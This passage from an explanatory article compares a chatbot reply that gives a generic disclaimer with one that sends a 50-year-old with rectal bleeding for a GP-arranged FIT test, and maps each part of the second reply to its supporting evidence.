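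Warnings can also be too rare. If a chatbot mentioned doctors only for heavy bleeding, users would keep paying attention to its warnings, but it would fail to warn people who need a doctor for other symptoms.

### Two replies to the office worker

Suppose the worker has told the chatbot about the bloating, the unexplained blood, the relative's cancer and being 50. The first reply ends with a general disclaimer:

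> Bloating is often linked to diet. Beans, fizzy drinks and large meals are common causes, so cutting down on them for a few weeks may help. Small amounts of blood are usually due to haemorrhoids. I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this information is not a substitute for professional medical advice.

The second names the symptom, the examination, the time limit and the place to go:

> Diet could explain the bloating but not the blood. At 50, bleeding without a known cause needs a test, even if you feel well. The cause is usually minor, but it can be bowel cancer, and I can't tell which from a chat. It's important to contact your GP surgery this week, even if the bleeding stops, and ask about a FIT, which checks a stool sample for traces of blood. You could say, "I'm 50, I've noticed blood after using the toilet, and a close relative had bowel cancer." If you bleed heavily or feel faint, you need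 to call 999 or go to an emergency department. If the test is normal but the bleeding continues, you'll need to see your GP again.

By Sharma and colleagues' definition, only the first reply has a disclaimer. That reply also gives the worker a harmless explanation for both symptoms and no reason to get tested.

The evidence for the second reply varies from one part to another:

| Part of the second reply | Evidence behind it |
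|---|---|
| Bleeding at 50 needs a FIT | NICE recommends this, based on studies of cancer risk. |
| It names the worker's own symptom | Denecke and Gabarron recommend symptom-specific warnings but didn't test them. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but they were about the risks of AI. |
| It pairs the risk with something to do | Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also explained how to respond. This is good evidence, but not about chatbots. |
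| "I can't tell which from a chat" | A spoken disclaimer made people more likely to say they would contact a professional. |
| "This week" | The deadline is a judgment. None of the experiments on disclaimers tested one. |
| What to do if the bleeding gets heavy or continues | NICE recommends safety-netting after a normal FIT. The experiments on disclaimers didn't test it. |
| Words to use with the surgery | Lists of questions helped cancer patients ask more, mainly when somebody explained or endorsed the list. Those patients already had appointments. |

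The details that could make the second reply persuasive could do the same for a wrong answer. People followed harmful advice more often when the voice assistant had repeated their question correctly. A reply that mentioned the worker's age, bleeding and family history, then confidently gave haemorrhoids as the cause, might do more harm than the vague first reply.
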